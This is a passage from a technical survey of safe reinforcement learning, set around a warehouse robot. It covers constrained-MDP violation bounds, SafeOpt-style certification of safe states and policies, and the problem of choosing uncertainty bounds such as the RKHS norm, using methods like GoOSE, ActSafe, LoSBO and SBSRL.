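Engineers are sometimes confident that a safe policy exists but don't know one. For this case, Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm, a primal-dual method that requires the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It aims below the budget by an amount that shrinks over time, which makes the multiplier rise faster than usual. The agent breaks the constraint in early episodes, but its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs. Episodes under the budget offset those over it in this total, so the constant does not limit the harm done in the dangerous episodes.

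Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues limit positive violation instead. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, spends its first episodes finding a strictly safe policy and estimating its margin, then passes both to S-OPS. All the violation occurs during this search, and its bound is of order $1/\zeta_{\max}^4$, so halving the largest available margin, $\zeta_{\max}$, multiplies the bound by 16. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two phases for agents with several objectives and proves that every policy after the first phase is safe.

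If even the safest policy only just meets the budget, no policy leaves a safety margin. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* that regret and positive violation can then both grow as √N. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing.

A warehouse could accept a bounded total cost during training if that cost were electricity or tyre wear. But when people are in the aisles, searching for a safe policy by trial and error endangers them, so engineers would do better to start with a slow controller that is known to be safe, even if it delivers very little.

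### How many episodes a good policy takes

Regret describes the whole of learning. Engineers may care more about how many episodes the agent needs before it can return one good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* answers this for two standards. *Strict feasibility* is the zero-violation result described earlier, in which the returned policy may fall short of the best reward by ε but must not exceed the budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, it may also exceed the budget by ε, and the number of episodes, up to logarithms, is only

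$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Under either standard, halving ε takes four times as many episodes, as is usual when estimating an average. Under the relaxed standard, which allows small violations, the number of episodes needed matches the known minimum for learning without a constraint, so the constraint adds almost nothing to the learning time.

Guaranteeing zero violation multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H^2/\zeta_{\max}^2$. For episodes of 100 steps, that factor is 100 when the largest margin is 10, and 2,500 when it is 2. The algorithm uses a budget of d − Δ so that estimation errors do not push the true cost above d. This reduction can lower the reward by as much as $\Delta H/\zeta_{\max}$, so Δ has to be about $\varepsilon\zeta_{\max}/H$ to keep the loss near ε. The agent must then estimate costs to within Δ instead of ε, and the number of episodes grows with the inverse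 square of the allowed error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $1/\zeta_{\max}^2$ when there are no episodes and the agent is judged by its long-run average.

The episode counts for DOPE and its relatives all grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a robot that steers by camera. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) removes this dependence by assuming that a small number of hidden features determine the dynamics. Its bounds on regret and violation both grow as $N^{3/4}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, so 16 times as many episodes raise each bound eightfold, and it does not guarantee zero violation. The bounds also exclude the extra runs that the algorithm uses to learn the features. With 100 steps per run, there are 200 extra runs for every run the bounds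 cover, and a robot would have to make them on the same warehouse floor.

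## Enlarging the set of policies certified safe

Once the warehouse robot has a safe starting policy, it can enlarge its certified set. Many methods for doing this descend from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt assumes that similar options are about equally safe and works outwards from those already known to be safe.

### The certification rule

In the simplest case, the robot knows how it moves but not where it can safely go. Suppose the warehouse has put a new coating on the floor of one aisle, and the robot can measure its grip wherever it stands. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out a procedure for problems of this kind. It uses the following quantities:

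- $g(s)$ is the unknown safety value of state s, here its grip score, and h is the threshold. A state is safe if $g(s)\ge h$.
- $l_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$ are the lowest and highest values of $g(s)$ that fit the first t measurements at the chosen confidence.
- L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is a limit on how fast g can change with distance.
- $d(s,s')$ is the distance between two states.

The robot then repeats these steps:

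1. Start in a set of states known to be safe.
2. Compute the interval from $l_t$ to $u_t$ for every state. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve to noisy measurements and puts a band of uncertainty around it. Each new interval can only narrow the old one.
3. Certify a state s if some certified state $s'$ satisfies
$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$$
4. Find the *expanders*, which are certified states where a good measurement might certify something new. For these, $u_t(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for some uncertified $s'$.
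5. Drive to the expander with the widest interval, measure there, and return to step 2. Stop when every expander's interval is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

Suppose the threshold in the aisle is 0, the slope limit is 1 per metre, and the robot starts with the first 2 metres certified. It measures the grip at 2 metres until the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Half a metre further, the grip can be at most 0.5 lower, so it is still at least 0 and the rule certifies the floor up to 2.5 metres.

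How far the certified floor grows depends on the true grip, which the robot does not know. Suppose the grip is 0.3 × (4 − x) at x metres, so the floor is safe up to 4 metres, and suppose every interval is 0.2 wide and centred on the true value. At 2.5 metres the true grip is 0.45 and the lower bound is 0.35, which certifies the floor up to 2.85 metres. The lower bound there is 0.245, which extends it to about 3.1 metres. Each advance is 70% as long as the one before, so the certified floor never extends past 3.67 metres. The last third of a metre is safe, but its grip is too close to zero for the robot to tell. Intervals half as wide would move the stopping point to 3.83 metres, but would require about four times as many measurements at each spot.

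Wachi and Sui prove a general version of this. With high probability, every state the agent visits is safe, and after a finite number of steps the certified set includes every state that an agent could safely certify by learning g to within ε. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the number of states, the time needed to travel between them, and 1/ε².

### Being able to return

A robot can get stuck even where it has good grip, for instance at the bottom of a ramp it cannot climb. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, based their definition of safety on this problem. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other and so recover from any mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that has crashed. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it could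 get home with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%.

They argue that safety in this sense is a property of policies rather than states. Suppose each crossing of a weak floor plate has a 1% chance of breaking it and stranding the robot. A policy that crosses once each way and then stays home has about a 98% chance of getting the robot back. A policy that goes back and forth all day will almost certainly strand it, even though both policies take the same action at the plate.

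Uncertainty about the environment makes returning harder. If the way back is on the left in half the plausible models and on the right in the other half, each model has a route home, but a robot that cannot tell which model is correct has no reliable route. Planning with the average of the models is also unsafe. Suppose there are equal odds that the robot can always climb a ramp or can never climb it. In the average model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

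Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm instead checks a stricter condition. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition, and they prove that the resulting estimate of the chance of getting home is never too high. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then the most informative outward trip that keeps the estimate above the required level.

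The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its learning was measured by the fall in entropy, or uncertainty about the terrain, over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting home | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
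| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The explorer with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more, so in this case caution improved exploration. Planning with the average model and no penalty did just as badly, even with a 98% requirement. But the percentages are averages over all plausible models, so a policy could meet the 98% requirement and still be certain to strand the rover under one plausible model in 50, which a worst-case test would not allow.

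Later methods certify a state only if the agent can also return from it safely. Wachi and Sui require that the state passes the test in step 3, that the agent can reach it from the certified set, and that the agent can get back from it through states that also pass. SafeOpt did not need to check for a way back because it chooses settings rather than places to move to. It can try any certified option regardless of what it tried before, as Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*.

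### Certifying only what the task needs

SafeOpt learns about the whole boundary of the certified set, but the robot gains nothing by certifying the rest of the aisle if all the packing stations are within the first 2 metres. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an add-on for learning algorithms that ignore safety, designed to avoid this waste.

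GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of certified options and an optimistic set of options that could still turn out to be safe. It computes the optimistic set by replacing $l_t$ with the upper bound $u_t$ in the certification rule. The ordinary algorithm picks an option from the optimistic set. If the option is certified, the agent tries it. If not, the agent takes measurements at certified options that could help determine whether it is safe, until it either becomes certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the ordinary algorithm picks again.

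Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, everything the agent tries is safe. They also prove that the number of safety measurements is at most what full exploration could need in the worst case. Apart from those measurements, the ordinary algorithm behaves as if it had known the safe set from the start, and it keeps any performance guarantees it had.

On 800 random grid maps, GoOSE found a safe path to a goal with 2.5 times fewer measurements than an earlier method that explored everything. On 64 route-finding problems built from Martian terrain data, it needed 30% of the earlier method's measurements and 13% of its travel cost. A third algorithm, SEO, needed 38% and less than 1%, respectively, but it took about five times as long to compute as the earlier method and may fail to find a safe path that exists. The theorem does not strictly cover these runs, because Turchetta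 and colleagues used a simpler confidence setting than the proof requires and dropped the slope limit.

Wachi and Sui use a test to decide when the agent should stop certifying more states as safe. The agent assumes the highest plausible reward for states outside the certified set and the lowest plausible reward for states inside it, then finds the best plan under these assumptions. If even this plan stays inside the set, certifying more states is not worth the effort, so the agent turns to collecting reward.

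### From states to policies

Near-collisions depend on everything the robot does during a round, so a budget of 25 per round calls for certifying whole policies. One way is to apply SafeOpt to a policy's parameters, treating each combination of values as a point and measuring the distance between points. As and colleagues report that such methods have been safe and efficient on real machines, but only for simple controllers with a few parameters. Neural networks have far too many parameters for these methods.

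In ActSafe, they compare what policies do instead of how their parameters differ. A new policy π joins the certified set if some certified policy π′ satisfies

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

Here $P_n(\pi')$ is the pessimistic estimate of the cost of π′, and D limits how much more π could cost:

$$D(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2C_{\max}\}+T\,C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma,\,1\}\Big)\Big]$$

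Here $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step $t$, and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step. The constants $L_c$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the costs and the dynamics can change, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise. The first term covers the possibility that a different action costs more immediately. The second covers the possibility that it leads to a different state, which could raise the cost of every later step.

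The rule allows only tiny changes to a policy. Suppose the certified policy has a pessimistic cost of 18 and the budget is 25. With 100 steps per round, a noise level of 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, two policies whose actions differ by Δ at every step have a distance of about 100,000Δ. The new policy qualifies only if Δ is below 0.00007. In their proofs, As and colleagues use this rule, but their implementation checks the pessimistic cost of each candidate policy directly.

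The bound on the length of ActSafe's exploration phase is also far from practical. It contains the sixth power of the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on tasks where a simulated robot steers by camera. They replaced the confidence set with a handful of neural networks trained on the same data, and treated disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. Because a network with random weights cannot certify any policy as safe, they let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data before the safety requirement took effect. For a warehouse robot that makes 50 rounds of 100 steps a day, this warm-up would take 40 days of supervised driving. Afterward, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than earlier algorithms did, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

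Exploring for its own sake helped when rewards were rare. On three tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe did far better than a version that optimized only the reward, and broke the constraint once.

### Learning the dynamics in one continuous run

ActSafe assumes that the agent returns to a starting state after each episode, but many machines cannot be reset this way. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns in a single uninterrupted run and must obey its constraints at every step, not just on average. The agent knows the constraints but not its own dynamics. It starts in a safe set of states, where it can remain indefinitely and travel between any two points.

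Prajapat and colleagues consider plans that bring the agent back to this safe set within a fixed number of steps. *Pessimistic* policies obey the constraints under every model in the confidence set, and *optimistic* ones do so under at least one model. If the confidence set contains the true dynamics, the truly safe policies lie in between:

$$\Pi^{\text{pessimistic}}\subseteq\Pi^{\text{true}}\subseteq\Pi^{\text{optimistic}}$$

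The agent runs only pessimistic policies. As data rule out models, the inner set grows and the outer set shrinks.

Prajapat and colleagues show that an agent can gather useful data without knowing its dynamics well enough to steer precisely to the most informative state. The agent picks a pessimistic policy that would reach a highly uncertain state if some plausible model were correct. If the agent reaches that state, it takes a measurement there. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been wrong at some point along the path, where the agent has also collected data.

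They call the result *maximum safe dynamics learning*. With high probability, the agent obeys its constraints at all times and finishes exploring after a finite number of plans. By then, it has certified essentially every policy that is safe with a margin of ε and reachable by gradual changes through other safe policies. The margin cannot be smaller than an amount proportional to the noise. If small errors in the state can grow from step to step, the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with plan length.

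The second algorithm, SageDynX, learns only as much about the dynamics as the task requires. It stops exploring when the reward guaranteed by the best pessimistic policy is close to the most that any optimistic policy could earn. The agent can always return safely to its starting set, but it does not have to do so before making a new plan.

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone subject to aerodynamic forces. They compared it with exploring first, for 1,000 steps with the car and 500 with the drone, and then pursuing the task, as ActSafe does. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret on both tasks. This supports Wendl and colleagues' objection to a separate exploration phase, which SOOPER avoids by using a single objective. Planning was fast enough for real-time control, at about 32 milliseconds per plan for the car.

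No algorithm can make this kind of learning cheap for complicated machines. For very smooth dynamics with n state variables, Prajapat and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of measurements of at least the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{n/2}$$

where σ is the noise level and B measures how complex the dynamics can be. SageDynX comes with a similar guarantee, but its exponent is 2n instead of n/2. For the car, which has four state variables, that is 8 instead of 2. With rougher dynamics, the logarithm in the lower bound gives way to a power of 1/ε that increases with n, so each extra state variable adds much more to the number of measurements.

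### Safe policies that enlargement cannot reach

If the grip in the aisle falls below the threshold at 4 metres but the floor is safe again from 5 metres on, the robot will never certify the far end by the rule above, however accurate its measurements are. A lower bound of 0.5 certifies everything within half a metre, and if the slope limit is correct, all of that floor is safe. A certified stretch therefore cannot extend across an unsafe spot.

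Policies can be cut off from each other in the same way. A robot may be able to pass a pillar in the middle of the aisle safely on either side, but if it shifts its path gradually from one side to the other, it will at some point drive into the pillar. For this reason, Prajapat and colleagues limit their theorem to policies connected to the starting set. If the robot starts with policies that pass on the left and the best policy passes on the right, the guarantee covers only the best policy that passes on the left.

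The simplest remedy is a second starting point, since Yang and colleagues note that reaching a separate safe region would require restarting exploration inside it. Engineers could, for example, supply one certified policy for each side of the pillar. If the limit applies only to average cost, the coin-toss rule described earlier is another way to reach the other region.

A good model can also sometimes make it possible to certify a path on the right using measurements from the left. If the whole floor has the same coating and the pillar's location is known, those measurements may determine the dynamics accurately enough. But this requires knowing in advance that the two sides behave alike.

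### When the region and the model stop improving each other

Even a connected safe region may not become fully certified. Yang and colleagues study how far enlargement can go when the dynamics are unknown but free of random noise. Their model lists all the next states that are still possible for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state–action pairs in which every state is allowed and every possible next state has an action in the zone, so an agent that stays in the zone is safe indefinitely.

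Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that whole zone to update the model. The update replaces each list in the zone with the next state observed and removes any possibility elsewhere that would break the slope limit. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's uncertainty never increases and the zone never shrinks. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium after finitely many rounds. At that point, the zone is the largest that the model allows, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

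Ruling out every impossible transition is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a faster approximation that misses some. In a simulation of an object pushed along a line, it found the entire true feasible zone in 8 rounds without violating a constraint. In a pendulum task, it stopped after 14 rounds with a region smaller than the true feasible zone. The approximation may have caused the shortfall, or the equilibrium itself may be smaller than the true zone.

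The result on the first task depended heavily on two inputs. One was the assumed slope limit, whose true value was 1.73:

| Assumed slope limit | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

Overestimating the limit by 16% prevented almost all growth. The aisle example suggests why the change is so abrupt. On a continuous floor, a slope limit of 2 per metre would only halve each advance. But if the robot can stop only at marks 0.3 metres apart, a lower bound of 0.5 certifies just 0.25 metres, so the robot never reaches the next mark. The states in the simulation also lay on a grid. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high limit and lowering it until the zone grows to a useful size, but a limit below the true value can certify unsafe actions.

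The other input was the region where the agent already knew the dynamics. When this region extended to a radius of 1 around the resting point, the agent found 0.4% of the true zone, and when the radius was 2, it found all of it. Much greater initial uncertainty outside the region only increased the number of rounds from 3 to 11. A first safe policy that covers slightly more ground can therefore determine whether enlargement happens at all.

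### The cost of computing certificates

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data requires eight times as much computation. This is a problem for a robot that has to certify its next move as safe with a small on-board computer.

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The simplest version estimates the grip at each spot as the plain average of all measurements within a distance λ. On a map with a fixed number of cells, the robot only has to store a few running sums for each cell. A new measurement changes only the sums for cells within λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

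The price is a limit on accuracy. The error in the estimate is at most

$$L\lambda+\text{a noise term that shrinks as data accumulate}$$

because the grip at a neighbouring spot can differ by as much as Lλ. In the aisle, with a slope limit of 1 per metre and λ = 0.1 metres, the guaranteed error never falls below 0.1. If the estimates are centred on the true grip, the robot can therefore never certify past 3.67 metres, however long it measures. A smaller λ would move the stopping point, but each estimate would then draw on fewer measurements.

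Murali and colleagues prove, as Wachi and Sui did for their method SNO-MDP, that every visited state is safe with high probability and that exploration ends after a finite number of steps. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one within the safe region, but the accuracy limit makes this guarantee loose. With the settings in their experiments, the final policy could fall short of the best one by slightly over 16, where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100.

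Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, with SNO-MDP on a map of Martian terrain. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computation to explore, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and 35 seconds to collect reward in the later phase, compared with 76. It never entered an unsafe state, while SNO-MDP did so once. They also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe and SNO-MDP only 674. But the map they describe has only 1,600 cells (40 × 40), a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of its cells and the nearly threefold gain is doubtful. CoLSafe-MDP is more cautious per measurement and needs more measurements, so it suits a rover with a slow processor better than a robot in a warehouse, where every extra measurement means another trip past people.

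## Setting the uncertainty bound behind the certificate

A certificate's reliability depends on its confidence set, a band of half-width $\beta_n\sigma_n$ around the best estimate. The robot's data determine $\sigma_n$, but $\beta_n$ depends partly on a number that engineers must supply before the first measurement.

### How irregular the unknown function may be

A Gaussian process uses a *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$ for how similar the values at two points should be. For two spots a few centimetres apart in the coated aisle, $k$ is close to 1, and for distant spots it is close to 0. The regression computes the best estimate $μ$ and the uncertainty $σ$ from the kernel and the measurements.

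The kernel does not limit how high or how abrupt the unknown function can be. For that, the theory uses the function's *norm* (in full, its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space). If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps centred at points $x_i$, its norm is given by

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|f\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$$

Suppose k is 0.9 for two neighbouring spots. A grip score of 0.5 at both spots requires a norm of at least 0.51, while a drop from 0.5 to −0.5 requires at least 2.24. Engineers who assume the norm is at most B = 2 therefore rule out the drop before the robot takes a measurement.

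A standard result then gives an interval that holds everywhere and at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\Big(B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_t+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}\Big)\,\sigma_t(x)$$

Here R is the size of the measurement noise, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much the robot could learn about f from the measurements. Suppose σ is 0.1 at some spot, the noise term is 1.5 and the estimated grip is 0.5. With B = 2 the interval is ±0.35, so the robot can certify the spot as safe, but with B = 10 the interval is ±1.15 and it cannot.

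Researchers still commonly take B as given. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extend the theory to other kinds of noise, but both assume that the norm or a bound on it is known.

### Why nobody knows B

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that engineers cannot derive B from what they usually know about a machine. The norm has several mathematical descriptions, such as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but none of them turns that knowledge into a usable value of B. Calculations from samples of the function give lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound.

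Many implementations avoid the problem by setting β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. If the Gaussian process is a correct model, β = 2 gives an interval that contains the true value at any one point about 95% of the time. But a certificate requires the interval to hold at every point at once. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, using 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the function fell outside the interval somewhere in 27% of the data sets, with large differences between functions. The test was demanding because they took measurements from only a quarter of the range they checked.

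They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. The last column gives the value of the best option found, measured from the safety threshold, as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
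| B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.86%, below the 1% limit, but on the worst function more than 13% of runs broke the constraint. The guarantee has to hold for whichever function the robot faces, so a low average is not enough. Choosing a large B as a precaution can prevent exploration, which happened in two-thirds of runs with double the correct value and in almost a third with the correct value.

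An error in the kernel can also cause violations. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a kernel whose length scale was four times too long, and it broke the constraint even with the norm set to its true value. Their figures for this test conflict, however. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function, and the overall rate cannot be higher than the rate on the worst function.

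### Estimating the norm from data

The curve a Gaussian process fits to data usually has a smaller norm than the true function, because it includes only the irregularities needed to fit the data. Its norm tends to grow as measurements are added. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses the rate at which the approximation error shrinks to estimate the value the norm will approach.

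*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) instead generates random functions that fit the measurements and computes their norms. Its guarantee assumes that the average norm of these functions is at least the true norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with the assumption that the true norm behaves like one more draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. It generates 1,000 random functions, discards those with the largest norms, up to about 80, and uses the largest remaining norm as B.

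In a test on 200 functions, this estimate was too low only twice. But the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, so they resembled the functions used to produce the estimate. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real function, so their assumption amounts to a prior belief about it. With their settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is probably too low for a warehouse.

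They also tested the method on policies that were already safe. They trained neural networks on six simulated control tasks and then changed the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar-landing task. The algorithm learned a constant correction of one to eight numbers to each network's actions. It improved the reward on all six tasks without violating a constraint. SafeOpt often broke the constraint when the guessed norm was small, and it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when the guess was large. On a real pendulum, the new method improved a controller by tuning two settings over 30 experiments, all of them safe.

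Part of the improvement came from estimating separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. A controller can be stable at one setting and unstable at a slightly different one, so performance can drop sharply at the edge of the safe region. A single norm for the whole range has to allow for that drop everywhere, even where the controller behaves smoothly.

### Relying on a slope limit alone

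Fiedler and colleagues propose removing B from the safety test altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a slope limit L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. After measuring a value y at x, it applies SafeOpt's certification rule with y − E as the lower bound, so it certifies every point x′ for which

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$$

The Gaussian process only helps choose where to measure next, so a poor kernel or a wrong β can slow exploration but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty.

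On the 100 functions in the table, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start exploring in only 0.018% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the best possible performance. However, it has not been proven to eventually explore everything it safely could. Its slope limit in the test was also calculated from the true function and then raised by 10%. Engineers would rarely have such a precise figure, and in the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, overestimating the limit by 16% stopped almost all growth.

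Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope limit and the noise limit are usually unknown too. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting the slope limit from physics or an accurate simulator. This makes LoSBO easier to justify than a guessed B, because an engineer can at least reason about how quickly grip changes along a floor. The noise limit remains a problem when errors are Gaussian, because Gaussian errors have no maximum size.

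### Accepting a fixed share of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about how smooth the constraint function is. In exchange, their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, allows a chosen share of trials to be unsafe. *Online conformal prediction* adjusts the width of the intervals according to past mistakes. The algorithm keeps a score e, which it updates after every trial:

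$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\alpha\,(v_t-a)$$

Here $v_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $a$ is a target derived from the tolerated share of violations. As $e$ rises from 0 towards 1, $\beta$ rises from 0 towards infinity. Once $e$ reaches 1, the agent may use only the options known to be safe at the start.

Suppose the robot has 200 trials, of which 10% may be unsafe, and the step size is 0.5. The formula sets a to about 0.085. If e starts at 0 and the first three trials are unsafe, e rises to 1.37, and the robot must stay with its original safe options for the next nine trials. If the robot can observe violations without error, the algorithm guarantees at most 20 unsafe trials. If the observations are noisy, it meets that limit with a chosen probability.

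As with the Lagrangian multiplier, caution increases only after something has gone wrong. The guarantee also counts every unsafe trial equally, however severe.

### Testing each policy on sampled models

The bound B also matters when the robot certifies whole policies. Vignola and colleagues, who check each policy on sampled models instead of searching for the worst one, call their algorithm SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning). It works as follows:

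1. Start with a rough model of the dynamics, taken from a simulator or earlier data, and a bound B on the norm of its error.
2. Draw M random versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process centred on the rough model.
3. Before each episode, adjust the sampled models so that they stay inside the current confidence band.
4. Among policies that cost at most d − Δ in every sampled model and would visit sufficiently uncertain places, run the one with the highest reward under the best estimate.
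5. Update the band with the new data, and stop when no safe policy would visit enough uncertainty. Return the safe policy with the highest estimated reward.

The uncertainty requirement in step 4 replaces SOOPER's bonus and ActSafe's separate exploration phase. It has no effect when the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough.

The safety proof needs only one of the sampled models to be accurate. Suppose one stays within κ of the true dynamics everywhere. Its predicted cost then differs from the true cost by at most

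$$\Delta=\frac{\kappa\sqrt{n_x}\,T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise in the dynamics. Nobody knows which sample is the accurate one, so a policy has to pass in all of them.

The number of samples needed comes from a result in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025). To include an accurate model with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

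$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p=e^{-n_x\left(B^2/2+\psi(\kappa)\right)}$$

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that one random model is accurate in every state variable. A random function stays within κ of zero everywhere with probability $e^{-\psi}$, where ψ is the *small-ball exponent*. The term B²/2 accounts for a nonzero true error.

For four state variables, B = 2, a small-ball exponent of 3 and δ = 0.05, the exponent in p is −4 × (2 + 3) = −20. This guarantees only about a 2-in-a-billion chance that a random model is accurate, so the formula requires about 1.5 billion samples. With B = 3, it requires about 32 trillion. The choice of B therefore matters even more with sampling, because the number of samples grows exponentially with B².

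An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. For 100-step rounds with a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, Δ is 200,000κ. If the safe starting policy costs at most 18 in every plausible model and the budget is 25, Δ can be at most 7, so κ can be at most 0.000035. The rough model must already be almost exact for a random function to have a 5% chance of staying that close to zero everywhere.

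### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses. In the four-variable example, the formula would guarantee only about a 6 in 100 million chance that 30 samples include an accurate model. But the formula covers the worst case, and they report that far fewer samples than it requires are enough in practice.

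On the simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

These runs departed from the theorem in other ways. The algorithm sampled each step's outcome separately instead of keeping 30 fixed models, and it penalized violations instead of ruling them out. In a separate comparison, a version with fixed models, as in the theorem, also had no violations.

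Gaussian processes become too slow for complicated robots, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version with an ensemble of five neural networks. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. After pretraining on recorded data, the ensemble version stayed within the cost limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, which also uses an ensemble.

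The next experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting tyres. The cost measured the energy lost in collisions, so the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 steps of real driving data. Over three runs of 75 further episodes each, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and kept the average cost within budget. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs.

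The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the Gaussian-process version keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. This requires that B is correct, the number of samples meets the formula, and the starting policy is safe by a margin in every initially plausible model. Vignola and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to the neural version. Nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the true dynamics, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

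Engineers can check an ensemble's *calibration* by setting aside some recorded steps and counting how often the true next state falls inside the predicted range. If a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes contains only 80%, it is too narrow. But this check covers only the situations in the recordings. The race car's recordings came from the safe starting policy, while the improved policy may drive faster or closer to the tyres.

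Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks on the cart-pole task. Five were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles stayed further below it but earned slightly less reward. Engineers can therefore add networks to make the robot more cautious, but no theorem gives the number needed to bring the chance of a violation below a given level.

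## Running a new policy with a safe fallback

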